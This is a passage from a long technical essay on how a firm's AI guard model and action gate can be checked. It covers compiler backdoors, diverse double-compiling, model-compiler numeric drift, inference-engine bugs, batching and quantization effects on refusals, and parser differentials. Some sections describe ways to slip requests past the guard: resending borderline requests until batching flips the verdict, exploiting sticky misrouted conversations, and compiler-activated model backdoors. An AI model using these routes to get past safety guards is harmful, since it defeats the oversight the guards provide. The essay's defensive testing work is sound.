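1. **A program can print its own source code.** It contains a copy of its text as data, and it can carry any amount of extra material along.
2. **A compiler's machine code can contain facts that its source no longer states.** The C compiler is itself written in C. To add a new symbol for a tab character, Thompson first had to write the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source. After compiling that version, he could replace the number with the symbol, because the installed compiler already translated the symbol to 11.
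3. **A backdoor can persist in the same way.** Thompson changed the compiler so that it treated two programs specially. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that he knew. When it compiled the C compiler, it added both of these changes to the new copy. He installed this version and restored the clean source. From then on, compiling the clean source produced another tampered compiler.

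Thompson's original code for the attack is short, at 99 lines plus a 20-line script. Cox obtained it and ran it on a simulated 1970s machine, as described in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). He also wrote a version for the Go compiler, to cover a modern language. Thompson let one other group at Bell Labs copy the tampered compiler, and it spread no further. That group noticed something wrong because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

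A compiler like this could recognise the source of the firm's gate and omit the refusals from the compiled program. Reviewers could read the source of both the gate and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Writing the gate in an interpreted language such as Python doesn't avoid the problem, because the interpreter is also a program that someone compiled.

### Diverse double-compiling

A tampered compiler can't be trusted to rebuild itself from clean source. Building it with a second compiler and comparing the two files doesn't directly reveal tampering, because even untampered compilers produce different machine code from the same source. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) solves this problem by compiling twice, an idea Henry Spencer sketched in a short 1998 posting.

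Suppose the firm suspects compiler A, which builds its gate. It needs A's source and the source of A's parent P, the compiler that supposedly built A. P is often an older version of A. The firm also needs a trusted compiler T from an independent supplier. It then takes four steps:

1. **Repeat the original build.** Compile A's source with P and check that the result is identical to A. A tampered compiler can pass this test, but a failure shows that the firm lacks some detail of how the supplier built A.
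2. **Compile P's source with T.** The result, P′, has different machine code from P but should do the same job, because both come from the same source.
3. **Compile A's source with P′.** Call the result A′.
4. **Compare A′ with A, bit by bit.**

If c(s, K) stands for what compiler K produces from source s, then

A′ = c(source of A, c(source of P, T))

If P matches its source code, P and P′ are two translations of one program, so they should produce the same output from the same input, and A′ should be identical to A. If P or A contains a hidden backdoor, A′ will lack it and the comparison will fail, unless T contains a matching backdoor.

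The comparison also fails if P's output depends on anything besides its input, such as the time of day, so P has to be deterministic. T can be slow and can produce code for a different kind of chip, as long as it correctly compiles the one program it is given.

Wheeler tried the method on several compilers. With tcc, a small C compiler, the files differed at first because tcc mishandled some small numbers and left two bytes of certain values unset. After he worked around both problems, the files matched. He then tested a pair of Lisp compilers that another researcher had written to illustrate Thompson's attack. The files matched for the untampered compiler but not for the tampered one, where the list of differences pointed to the login program.

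The largest test used version 3.0.4 of GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, with Intel's compiler as T. Wheeler found that the files differed at first because GCC's build procedure, contrary to its documentation, reused a library instead of rebuilding it. He also had to use the same folder name as in the original build, because GCC stored that name in its output. An earlier attempt to check the GCC shipped with the Fedora version of Linux had failed because Fedora hadn't kept enough information to repeat the build.

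All the mismatches in tcc and GCC had innocent causes, though some took a long time to trace. The only malicious compiler in the tests was a small teaching example. The case that the method would catch a real one rests mainly on Wheeler's computer-checked proof and on how well the proof's assumptions match the actual build.

The firm still has to trust the machine that runs the test, the program that compares the files, and T. But T only has to be free of backdoors that affect this test, and the firm can choose T after any attack has taken place. Someone also has to read the source of A and P, since a backdoor written openly in the source passes the comparison. An attacker could put one into the source of a single release and remove it from the next, so Wheeler recommends repeating the test for every release. Subverted hardware could also defeat the method.

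Diverse double-compiling has rarely been used publicly. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes one case, the compiler of GNU Mes, which aims to build a whole operating system from a very small starting program. Its developers got identical files on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC. Wheeler considers this only limited evidence because all three runs used the same family of compiler. Go's developers instead build each version of their compiler from an earlier one, in a chain that starts with a version written in C, so no step guarantees that a self-copying backdoor survives.

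The firm probably won't run the test itself, but it can choose a compiler that others have checked and confirm that its own copy has the same cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents. This covers the gate and the other ordinary programs, but not the guard model's weights, which nobody can rebuild bit for bit.

### Compilers that attackers have subverted

Real attackers have used simpler methods than Thompson's. In the XcodeGhost attack of 2015, they persuaded developers to install a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone and Mac apps. The counterfeit added malicious code to the apps it built, including WeChat and Angry Birds 2, and the infected apps reached Apple's App Store. According to Wheeler's page, the security company FireEye put the number of infected apps at more than 4,000.

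XcodeGhost confirms Thompson's main point, since reading an infected app's source would have revealed nothing. But a developer could have avoided the attack by comparing the installer with Apple's official one. Diverse double-compiling would have been far more work than necessary.

Wheeler also records three smaller or less well-measured cases:

| Case | What the attackers changed |
|---|---|
| Induc (2009) | A virus altered installed copies of the Delphi compiler, which then infected every program they built |
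| ShadowHammer (disclosed 2019) | One changed line made developers' tools use a substitute library; at least three gaming companies were targets |
| Octopus Scanner (2020) | Malware added backdoors to software projects in the NetBeans programming tool |

He adds one story of a compiler that reinfected itself when its victims rebuilt it from source, but the story relies on one programmer's recollection. We can't calculate a rate from these cases because nobody knows how many compilers anyone has checked, and a perfect version of Thompson's attack would never have been detected. Still, a hidden backdoor has to keep recognising its targets as their source code changes, and a bug exposed Thompson's own. Cox also points out that attackers have much easier options, such as publishing a malicious package.

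An invented rate shows how much this matters for each claim. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance in any month that someone has subverted the compiler behind the guard model's software. At worst, all 1,000 forbidden requests would then get through instead of the usual 50. This raises the expected number that get through by 950 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.1 a month, which is negligible. For claim B, the same 1 in 10,000 could be one of the larger terms in the bound, so the firm should first check the compilers that build the sandbox and the operating system.

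### Ordinary compiler bugs

A compiler can also miscompile a program by accident, producing code that does something other than what the source says, usually without warning. The best-known attempt to find such bugs is the 2011 Csmith study by Xuejun Yang and colleagues. Csmith generates random C programs whose meaning the language standard fully determines. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared checksums of the final values. If the checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

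"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program, including CompCert, the C compiler with a correctness proof. CompCert's silent errors came from its unproved front end, which reads the source text. The tests found none in its proved optimisation stages, where the other compilers had many bugs.

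*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), which describes the use of CompCert in control software for nuclear plants, reports that in tests on randomly generated programs, CompCert's bug rate was orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers. But random programs look little like a real action gate, so neither study shows how likely a compiler is to break the firm's gate.

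The firm can estimate that chance more directly by building the gate with two unrelated compilers, running both versions on the same recorded commands, and comparing the verdicts. If a million independent commands produced no disagreement, the 3/n rule would put the rate of disagreement on similar traffic below about three in a million. The test would still miss an error that both compilers share, or a backdoor like Thompson's, which changed nothing unless someone typed a particular password.

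A disagreement may also come from the gate's source. The C standard does not define the result of some operations, such as reading past the end of an array, so compilers may handle them in any way. The firm would then have to correct the source, whichever compiler it kept.

### What a proof still trusts

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, state CompCert's theorem roughly as follows: if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program runs without undefined behavior, then the compiled code has the same observable behavior as the source. The second condition matters for guards because a gate that reads past the end of a command has undefined behavior, so the theorem does not cover it.

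The theorem also depends on parts that nobody has proved. Monniaux and Boulmé discuss most of them, and *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) itemises them:

| Trusted part | What it does | Known trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Coq's proof checker | Checks every step of the proof | Coq as a whole has had about one critical bug a year |
| Coq's extractor and the OCaml compiler | Turn the proved program into one that runs | No extractor bug known to make CompCert miscompile |
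| Front end | Turns C text into the form that the proof covers | The silent errors from the Csmith study |
| Formal definition of C | States what a source program means | Occasional departures from the C standard |
| Assembly expansion | Writes out instructions for tasks such as copying memory | Not proved |
| Conventions for calling other code | Let the program use libraries built by other compilers | Must match the other compiler's |

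Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that a bug in Coq has let a false theorem about CompCert through by accident. The developers would have had to trigger the bug unknowingly, in a way that escaped both inspection and testing. A misunderstanding about C seems more likely to cause harm. In one case, CompCert applied the wrong rule about which of two variables a name referred to, and so gave a list three bytes where the standard required four.

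CompCert also shows how to keep a complicated program out of the trusted computing base. An unproved routine handles the hard problem of choosing which values to keep in a chip's few fast storage slots, and CompCert treats its answer as a suggestion that other code can check. Lampson and colleagues treated answers from their remote servers the same way.

The microkernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when its designers published their proof in 2009. The proof showed that the C code did what its specification said. It assumed that the following were correct:

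- the C compiler
- the assembly code
- the code that starts the machine
- the hardware, including the way the kernel manages its caches

The designers later addressed the first assumption. They could have compiled the kernel with CompCert, but Heiser, quoted by Monniaux and Boulmé, objects that the kernel's proof and CompCert's use different logics and might rest on different interpretations of C. He prefers translation validation, in which an ordinary compiler (here GCC) compiles the kernel and a separate tool then proves that this particular output matches the source. Compiler bugs then don't threaten the kernel, as long as the tool catches any that affect it.

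*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the trusted base into three categories that an assessor can use to sort such assumptions: formal models of components, components without a model, and the tools that check the proof. *Granite* (2026), which verifies a processor design, describes its trusted base unusually clearly. The trusted parts include about 700 lines that specify the processor's behavior, models of the memory and the outside world, the proof checker, and the program that prints the finished circuit. The processor design is outside the base because the proof covers it. If a vendor calls its action gate "formally verified", the firm should ask for a similar list.

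### Where verified systems fail

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with computer-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data consistent across several servers. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and looked for bugs already known from similar systems. They found 16 bugs:

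| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unproved code between the proved program and the network or disk | 11 | The server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Tools that run the proof | 3 | A fault could make the tool accept incorrect programs |
| Specification or test case | 2 | The specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once |
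| Protocols, the proved rules for keeping copies consistent | 0 | |

The researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs and found none, although mature systems without proofs have many. IronFleet had the least unproved code and no shim-layer bugs.

One of the shim-layer bugs would be serious in an action gate. Verdi separated commands with characters that could also occur inside a request, so the server could read one request as several commands. A gate with this bug might approve one command and pass on two. Five of the 11 shim-layer bugs were in code that sends or receives messages.

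The specification bug in IronFleet is harder to notice because the running system worked. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the detection of repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't require this detection. Users who assumed it did would have relied on an unproved guarantee.

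The bugs Fonseca and colleagues found are only limited evidence that verified systems fail mainly at their interfaces and specifications. To some extent this has to be true, because if the proof checker works, the proved code can't violate its specification. Fonseca and colleagues also excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware from their search, so they could hardly have found bugs there, and they examined only three research prototypes.

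The concentration of the bugs is more informative. The interface parts typically had only a few hundred lines. If each system had 300 to 500 such lines, the 16 bugs come to about 11 to 18 per thousand lines, compared with published estimates of 0.5 to 6 for ordinary code. The comparison is rough because the researchers searched unusually hard, but it suggests that short sections of code next to a proof deserve more attention than their length implies. CompCert's front end fits the same pattern.

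One bug that is hard to classify was in a Verdi function that came from proved code. The function crashed the server when one copy of the data had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. It ran out of memory for its nested calls, and the proof didn't cover memory use. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. When a guard crashes or hangs, the harm depends on what the rest of the stack does next. If the gate crashes and the agent's commands then run unchecked, claim B can fail even though every verdict the gate gave was correct.

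Proofs are also expensive, and the study doesn't show that they are the best use of the money. In a mailing-list message, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the fair comparison is with other ways of checking software that cost the same. That seems right, because a firm that can afford either a proof of its gate or a year of hard testing can't choose between them by counting bugs in systems without proofs. In *finding bugs in raft implementations*, Antithesis argues that production code is only as solid as its programmers' assumptions, even when they start from a formal specification. Antithesis sells testing, but the 11 shim-layer bugs support its argument.

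### Choosing what to prove and what to test

For the firm's guard code, a proof makes most sense for a small checker with fixed rules, such as the one in the Trinity design. The parser, the adapter that carries out approved actions and the definition of "outside the project folder" would then need the most testing. For example, a specification that treats file names only as strings doesn't cover which file the operating system will open.

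Such tests can take less work than a proof. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of testing tools that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found, partly by imitating awkward but permitted behavior, such as a network that delivers a message twice or a disk that saves only part of a file. The firm could test the connection between its gate and its sandbox the same way, by crashing the gate or cutting its reply short and checking that the agent's command doesn't run.

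Another of the tools disables pieces of the program and checks whether the proof then fails. The same method works for ordinary test suites. If the gate has 40 rules, the firm can switch them off one at a time and run all its tests after each change. Suppose six of the rules can each be switched off without any test failing. Those rules may be redundant, or the tests may never exercise them, in which case a compiler or a programmer could remove them without anyone noticing.

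## Checking model compilers, number formats and inference engines

The guard model needs its own compiler to prepare the neural network for a particular chip. An ordinary compiler must preserve a program's results exactly, but a model compiler may change the network's scores slightly to make it run faster. Scores can also change slightly when an inference engine groups requests or when the weights are stored in a shorter number format. Expected rounding and real faults can both change a verdict without producing an error message, so the firm has to tell them apart.

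All of this affects only claim A, as long as the engine can't alter the sandbox or its settings.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4, which sum to exactly 1,008. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

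Real formats are more precise, though some only modestly. FP32, a 32-bit format, has 23 bits for the fraction, so rounding a number near 1 shifts it by at most 0.00000006. The 16-bit format bf16, which many language models use, has seven fraction bits, and the shift can reach 0.004. A single score depends on a very large number of these rounding operations.

Model compilers reorder and merge operations to reduce the time spent moving numbers in and out of memory. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the original network adds 0.3 to 0.1x, subtracts 0.1 and divides by the square root of 1. The compiler replaces these steps with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but a computer rounds at different points in each.

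### Three kinds of equivalence

Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards that a compiled model C could meet, compared with the original model M:

- **Exact equivalence:** M and C give the same scores for every possible input.
- **Decision equivalence:** the scores may differ, but the label with the highest score is the same for every possible input.
- **Observed decision equivalence:** the highest-scoring label is the same for every input in a finite test set.

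Three image classifiers were each compiled with three compilers for two kinds of processor, and 100 random images were run through each of the 18 combinations. None met the exact standard. The largest differences in the scores ranged from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, but every label matched, so all 18 met the observed standard.

By the 3/n rule, 100 matching labels show only that fewer than about 3% of labels change. The small score differences are better evidence, because a tiny change in a score can change the label only when the decision was already very close.

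### When a label cannot change

Suppose that, for some input, compilation shifts no score by more than ε. Let a be the original model's highest score and b any of its other scores. After compilation, the first is at least a − ε and the second is at most b + ε, so the gap between them is at least

(a − ε) − (b + ε) = (a − b) − 2ε

If a − b is greater than 2ε, the gap stays above zero and the label can't change.

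For example, the firm's guard might give "unsafe" a score of 2.31 and "safe" a score of 2.28, a gap of 0.03. If no score shifts by more than 0.01, "unsafe" still scores higher. If scores can shift by 0.02, "unsafe" might fall to 2.29 while "safe" rises to 2.30, and the guard would let the request through.

This example assumes that the guard picks the label with the higher score, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, the guard blocks a request even if "unsafe" scores slightly lower than "safe". With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, the verdict switches when the "unsafe" score minus the "safe" score equals ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. The verdict can't change if the difference is more than 2ε away from that value.

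The number of requests within this range depends on the guard and on ε. Suppose the firm's requests are spread evenly at distances between 0 and 10 from the tipping point. If ε is 10⁻⁶, at most two requests in ten million are close enough to change, or about one every four years at 100,000 requests a month. If ε is 0.05, up to 1% of requests are close enough, including up to ten of the month's 1,000 forbidden ones. Rounding in FP32 is therefore negligible for claim A, but rounding in a much shorter format may not be.

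Chen and colleagues also deliberately searched for close decisions. They took 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, including one with over 220 million downloads, and compiled them with PyTorch's standard compiler. Starting from ordinary photographs, they adjusted the pixels until the original model's top two scores were almost equal, then checked whether the compiled model chose a different label. If it did, they kept replacing the least important pixels with random values as long as the label still changed at least 80% of the time. They call the remaining pixels a natural trigger, and they found such triggers in 31 of the 100 models.

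Decision equivalence therefore fails for at least those 31 models. This is a smaller threat to claim A than it may seem, because an attacker who can bring a request within a millionth of the guard's threshold can probably also push it past the threshold without exploiting the compiler.

Chen and colleagues also showed that an attacker can train a model that behaves normally until an unmodified compiler processes it, and then responds to a hidden trigger. Diverse double-compiling wouldn't detect this because nobody has tampered with the compiler, so the firm has to trust whoever trained the guard's weights.

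### Bugs in model compilers

The margin rule protects against rounding, but a compiler bug can shift a score by any amount. The popular inference engine vLLM uses the compiler included in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 296 problems that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them (19.2%), a compiled model gave wrong output without warning, and 58 were compiler crashes.

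Li and colleagues then studied 116 confirmed bugs of this silent kind. In about a fifth, the compiler mishandled an operation that overwrites numbers in place while another part of the program uses the same memory under a different name. Five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8% of the bugs in the study's benchmark, and none of those in the step that works out a model's structure from its Python code. A tool the researchers built around the patterns in these bugs found 23 new ones, 14 of them high-priority. A supplier's report that standard testing tools found nothing wrong with a compiled guard is therefore weak evidence that it was compiled correctly.

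Google has much larger test resources for XLA, the compiler for its TPU chips, and still finds many such bugs. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports that XLA's regular suite has nearly 200,000 test cases, or well over a million runs across different hardware. To find bugs the suite missed, Google began comparing the compiler's output under many settings, using operations from its real workloads. It also had groups of AI agents read the compiler's code, write tests and draft fixes. This work has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 findings are under review. Most of the fixed bugs were silent, partly because the team steered its agents away from crashes.

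One of the bugs made a program that should have written a value only to position 5 of a 300-entry list also write it to position 261, because an 8-bit counter starts again after 256 values. Another made a customer's evaluation score fall by a factor of 100 after a compiler update, because the compiled code overwrote partial sums instead of adding to them. Google's daily tests had flagged this second bug a few days earlier, but nobody had fixed it yet.

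Testing a model piece by piece can miss compiler faults. In one case, a program rounded some numbers to 16 bits and subtracted the results from the originals to find the rounding error. The XLA compiler merged these steps into one routine that kept everything in 32 bits and skipped the rounding, so all 131,072 results were zero. Splitting the routine to inspect it stored the numbers in 16 bits, which restored the rounding and hid the fault, so Google's engineers had to read the values from the chip while the merged routine ran.

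### Three faults in Claude in August 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes an XLA bug and two faults of other kinds that reached users of Claude models in August 2025. The faults affected the quality of Claude's answers, not a guard, but any of them could have affected a guard model running on the same servers.

| Fault | Start | Repair or reversal | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
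| Routing error | 5 August | From 4 September; complete on all platforms by 18 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (until 28 August), Sonnet 4 |
| XLA miscompilation | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |

The routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The error was much rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet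 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

Suppose the firm's guard ran on such servers and missed every forbidden request sent to the wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.4, it normally misses 40 forbidden requests a month. Misrouting 0.8% of traffic would add about eight misses, and claim A would still hold. Misrouting 16% for a whole month would add more than 150. The routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server would probably reach it again with the next message. A programmer who noticed that the guard never refused requests in one conversation could continue in it.

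A misconfiguration on Anthropic's TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. As a result, some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the configuration change and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

The XLA miscompilation dates back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU serving program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the serving program picks one from among the most probable. The model calculated these probabilities in bf16, but XLA converted some of the later steps to FP32 for speed. As a result, two steps that had to identify the same top token were comparing slightly different numbers. Anthropic's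 engineers added a workaround.

In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this code to remove the mismatch and deleted the workaround, which it thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the routine returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic switched to an exact routine and accepted a small loss of speed.

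This last bug was in the routine that picks a token, so it could have affected the firm's guard only if the stack waits for the guard to write "safe" or "unsafe". Reading the probability of "unsafe" directly doesn't require that routine.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't make the first repair until September, and it gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations didn't show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, which a guard that answers with one token can't do. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. The faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in traffic.

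Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two issues as resolved on 9 September. Three days later, the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3, so even the first announcement of a repair had come too early for some users.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noticed that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its output. A test that compares the output with the correct answer can run automatically before each release, and might have caught the bug when Anthropic deleted the workaround. Such tests can still miss bugs, and Anthropic says a later bug in Claude Code got past unit tests and several code reviews.

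### Bugs in inference engines

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 publicly reported bugs from five open-source engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp. Over 35% had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output, a feature that didn't work or an engine that stopped responding. A firm that monitors its guard only for crashes would miss more than a third of bugs like these. Crashes were most common during engine setup, where they accounted for 97% of 136 bugs.

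The mix of symptoms and causes was similar across the five engines, so switching engines probably wouldn't help the firm avoid any particular kind of bug. None of these figures is a failure rate, because nobody counted the requests the engines handled correctly.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, looked only at silent errors. They collected 90 from vLLM and another popular engine, SGLang, and analyzed the 70 that developers had already resolved:

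| Where the error came from | Share |
|---|---|
| The engine's own logic, such as how it schedules work | 30.6% |
| The engine's version of a particular model, including wrong settings and some chat templates | 25.5% |
| Specialized routines for the chip | 24.5% |
| Limited numerical precision, with no mistake in the logic | 19.4% |

The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was text that looked normal but scored worse on standard tests. In vLLM, for example, Google's Gemma 3 model lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning. The engine was misapplying a setting that limits how much of the earlier text some layers can use, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the error.

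About a quarter of the errors were in code specific to individual models. An engine with a good record on popular chat models may therefore have an error in its code for the firm's less common guard model. Reading the guard's output is unlikely to reveal the error, since a "safe" verdict looks the same whether or not the arithmetic behind it was right.

### Batching

An inference engine runs requests through the model in batches because the chip would otherwise be partly idle. Batch size can change how the chip divides up its sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. The same request can then get slightly different scores depending on how busy the servers are, even if the engine always picks the most probable token.

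*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching changes refusals. The main experiment gave three small chat models the same prompts under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring flagged 0.51% of results on safety prompts as changed, against 0.14% on ordinary questions. But when a reviewer read 63 of the flagged changes, only 17 were real. The others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. After this correction, the overall rate was about 0.16%.

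A larger test of 15 models found no general tendency for safety results to change more often than other results. The rate at which safety results changed ranged from zero to 2.39%, depending on the model. A model's type of safety training didn't predict this rate, but how often its text changed with the batch did. Most changes were towards refusal (159, compared with 81 towards compliance).

To check the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose results had appeared to change earlier. The results changed for 22 of them with vLLM's standard routines and for none with batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This shows that the order of the sums caused the changes, at least for three small models on one type of chip. Because Kadadekar chose the prompts for their instability, 22 in 55 isn't a rate for ordinary traffic.

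The study measured chat models' refusals, and a guard's verdicts may be more or less stable. If 0.16% of the firm's verdicts on forbidden requests changed, and every change turned a block into a pass, the guard would miss 1.6 more requests a month. At the rate of the least stable model, it could miss up to 24 more. Added to the usual 40 misses, that would violate claim A. An attacker could also resend a borderline request until it was processed in a batch where the guard passed it.

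Batch-invariant routines would remove this source of variation. The same request would then get the same scores each time, which would make every other test easier to interpret.

### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory and usually runs faster. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If these are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.47, and other weights shift by up to 0.067. Practical methods reduce the error by choosing a separate scale for each small group of weights, but it remains far larger than the rounding error of FP32. Because of this larger error, more requests are close enough to the threshold for their verdicts to change.

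Kadadekar reports that in related studies on the same software, quantization had much larger effects than batching, and recommends testing quantization first. Research cited in the same paper found that compressing a chat model can change its safety behavior in ways that ordinary task scores don't reveal. Chen and colleagues point to earlier attacks in which a model looks harmless until someone quantizes it.

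These results suggest that a miss rate measured on a 16-bit guard may not hold for a 4-bit copy. But they come from chat models and image classifiers, so the firm has to measure how many more requests its own quantized guard misses rather than estimate it from these results.

The loss may be partly recoverable. Suppose quantization lowers the logit for "unsafe" by 0.2, relative to "safe", on every request. Requests that used to get a probability between 0.40 and 0.45 would fall below the threshold of 0.4 and pass. Lowering the threshold to about 0.35 would restore the original verdicts. If quantization instead raises some logits and lowers others, no single threshold can restore every verdict, and the firm has to choose between more misses and more false alarms.

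### Testing the served guard against a reference

Compilers, engines, batching and quantization all act on the same scores, so one comparison can cover them together. The firm runs the same requests through the guard exactly as it serves them and through a slow, simple version of the same model. Gu and colleagues found that developers already compare engines in this way in about half of the silent errors they resolve. For the firm, the test would go as follows:

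1. **Record the served configuration.** This includes the exact weights, number format, compiler, engine version, settings and type of chip. If the firm uses two types of chip, it has two configurations to test.
2. **Set up the reference.** The original, unquantized weights run in FP32, one request at a time, in a plain implementation such as Hugging Face's Transformers library. The reference should not use the model compiler under test.
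3. **Give both versions the same token numbers.** Otherwise a difference in tokenization could look like a fault in the arithmetic.
4. **Run a varied set of requests.** The firm's 1,000 forbidden test requests should be in it, along with permitted ones, very long ones and as many as possible that score near the threshold. The served version should run them alone, in batches of several sizes and under normal load.
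5. **Compare the scores as well as the verdicts.** A score can be badly wrong without crossing the threshold on the requests in the test.

Suppose the reference blocks 960 of the 1,000 forbidden requests and the served guard blocks 957. The served guard might have lost five blocks and gained two, so the firm should look at all seven requests. If the reference gave each of them a probability close to 0.4, rounding is the likely cause, and the firm can adjust the threshold or use a longer number format. If one request went from 0.97 to 0.10, there is probably a bug, and other requests of the same kind may be getting through.

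For less obvious cases, Gu and colleagues use a ratio that allows for normal rounding. Let Y be the reference's output in full precision, X the reference's output in the shorter format that the served model uses, and S the served model's output. Then

R = (size of S − Y) ÷ (size of X − Y)

with a tiny constant added below the line to avoid division by zero. If the shorter format alone shifts the output by 0.02 and the served guard is off by 0.025, R is 1.25, which looks like rounding. If the served guard is off by 0.4, R is 20, and the firm should look for a bug. Gu and colleagues' tool calculates R for each part of the model in turn and looks for the point where it jumps. On known errors, it identified the faulty part at the first attempt 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30 per case.

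The firm shouldn't investigate every tiny difference. Cano and colleagues found that even a 5% rate of false reports makes compiler engineers ignore later reports. In their early tests, many false reports came from random inputs that made the arithmetic invalid, such as the square root of a negative number. Testing with real requests largely avoids this problem.

Agreement with the reference doesn't prove that the served guard is correct. The largest score difference in the test is only an estimate of ε, because a bug may affect a kind of request that the test set lacks. The two versions may also share a fault, such as a bug in a library they both use. The comparison also can't reveal misclassifications that come from the guard's weights, since the reference uses the same weights.

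The firm has to repeat the comparison after any change to the recorded configuration, including the removal of a workaround that seems unnecessary. The comparison also doesn't cover a server that someone later misconfigures. Anthropic responded to its routing error by planning to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The firm could do something similar by regularly sending every server forbidden test requests that the guard is known to block. A server with no working guard would fail on the first request. If a faulty server lets 5% of such requests through, the firm needs to send it 59 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one get through. The firm should send the requests directly to each server, because normal routing might never reach the faulty one.

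## Checking the action parser

The firm keeps its action gate out of claim B's trusted base on the condition that none of the gate, its parser and the shell can start a command outside the sandbox. If there is no sandbox, or if the gate's verdict can switch it off, claim B depends on the gate parsing each command the way the shell will. In recent tests of eight coding agents, gates often parsed commands differently from the shell.

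### Two readings of one command

In the usual design, the gate parses a command, approves it and passes the original string to a shell, which parses it again. The approval is based on the gate's parse, and the shell may parse the string differently.

A space in a file or folder name can cause two parsers to interpret the same action differently. If an agent issues a command to copy a file into a folder called "test data", one parser may treat "test data" as one name and another may treat it as two, so they identify different destinations for the copy. Security researchers call this a parser differential. It also occurs when two tokenizers split the same request differently.

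Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”*, point out that a disagreement between two parsers can destroy trust even if both handle the input safely. They extend Thompson's warning about compilers to inputs, because a complicated input directs the program that reads it much as a program directs a computer. In one of their examples, the Android program that checked an app's signature and the one that installed the app read the same compressed file differently, so an attacker could install content that nobody had signed. According to Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, the eventual remedy included using the same parser for both jobs.

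### Warnings from 2003 and 2011

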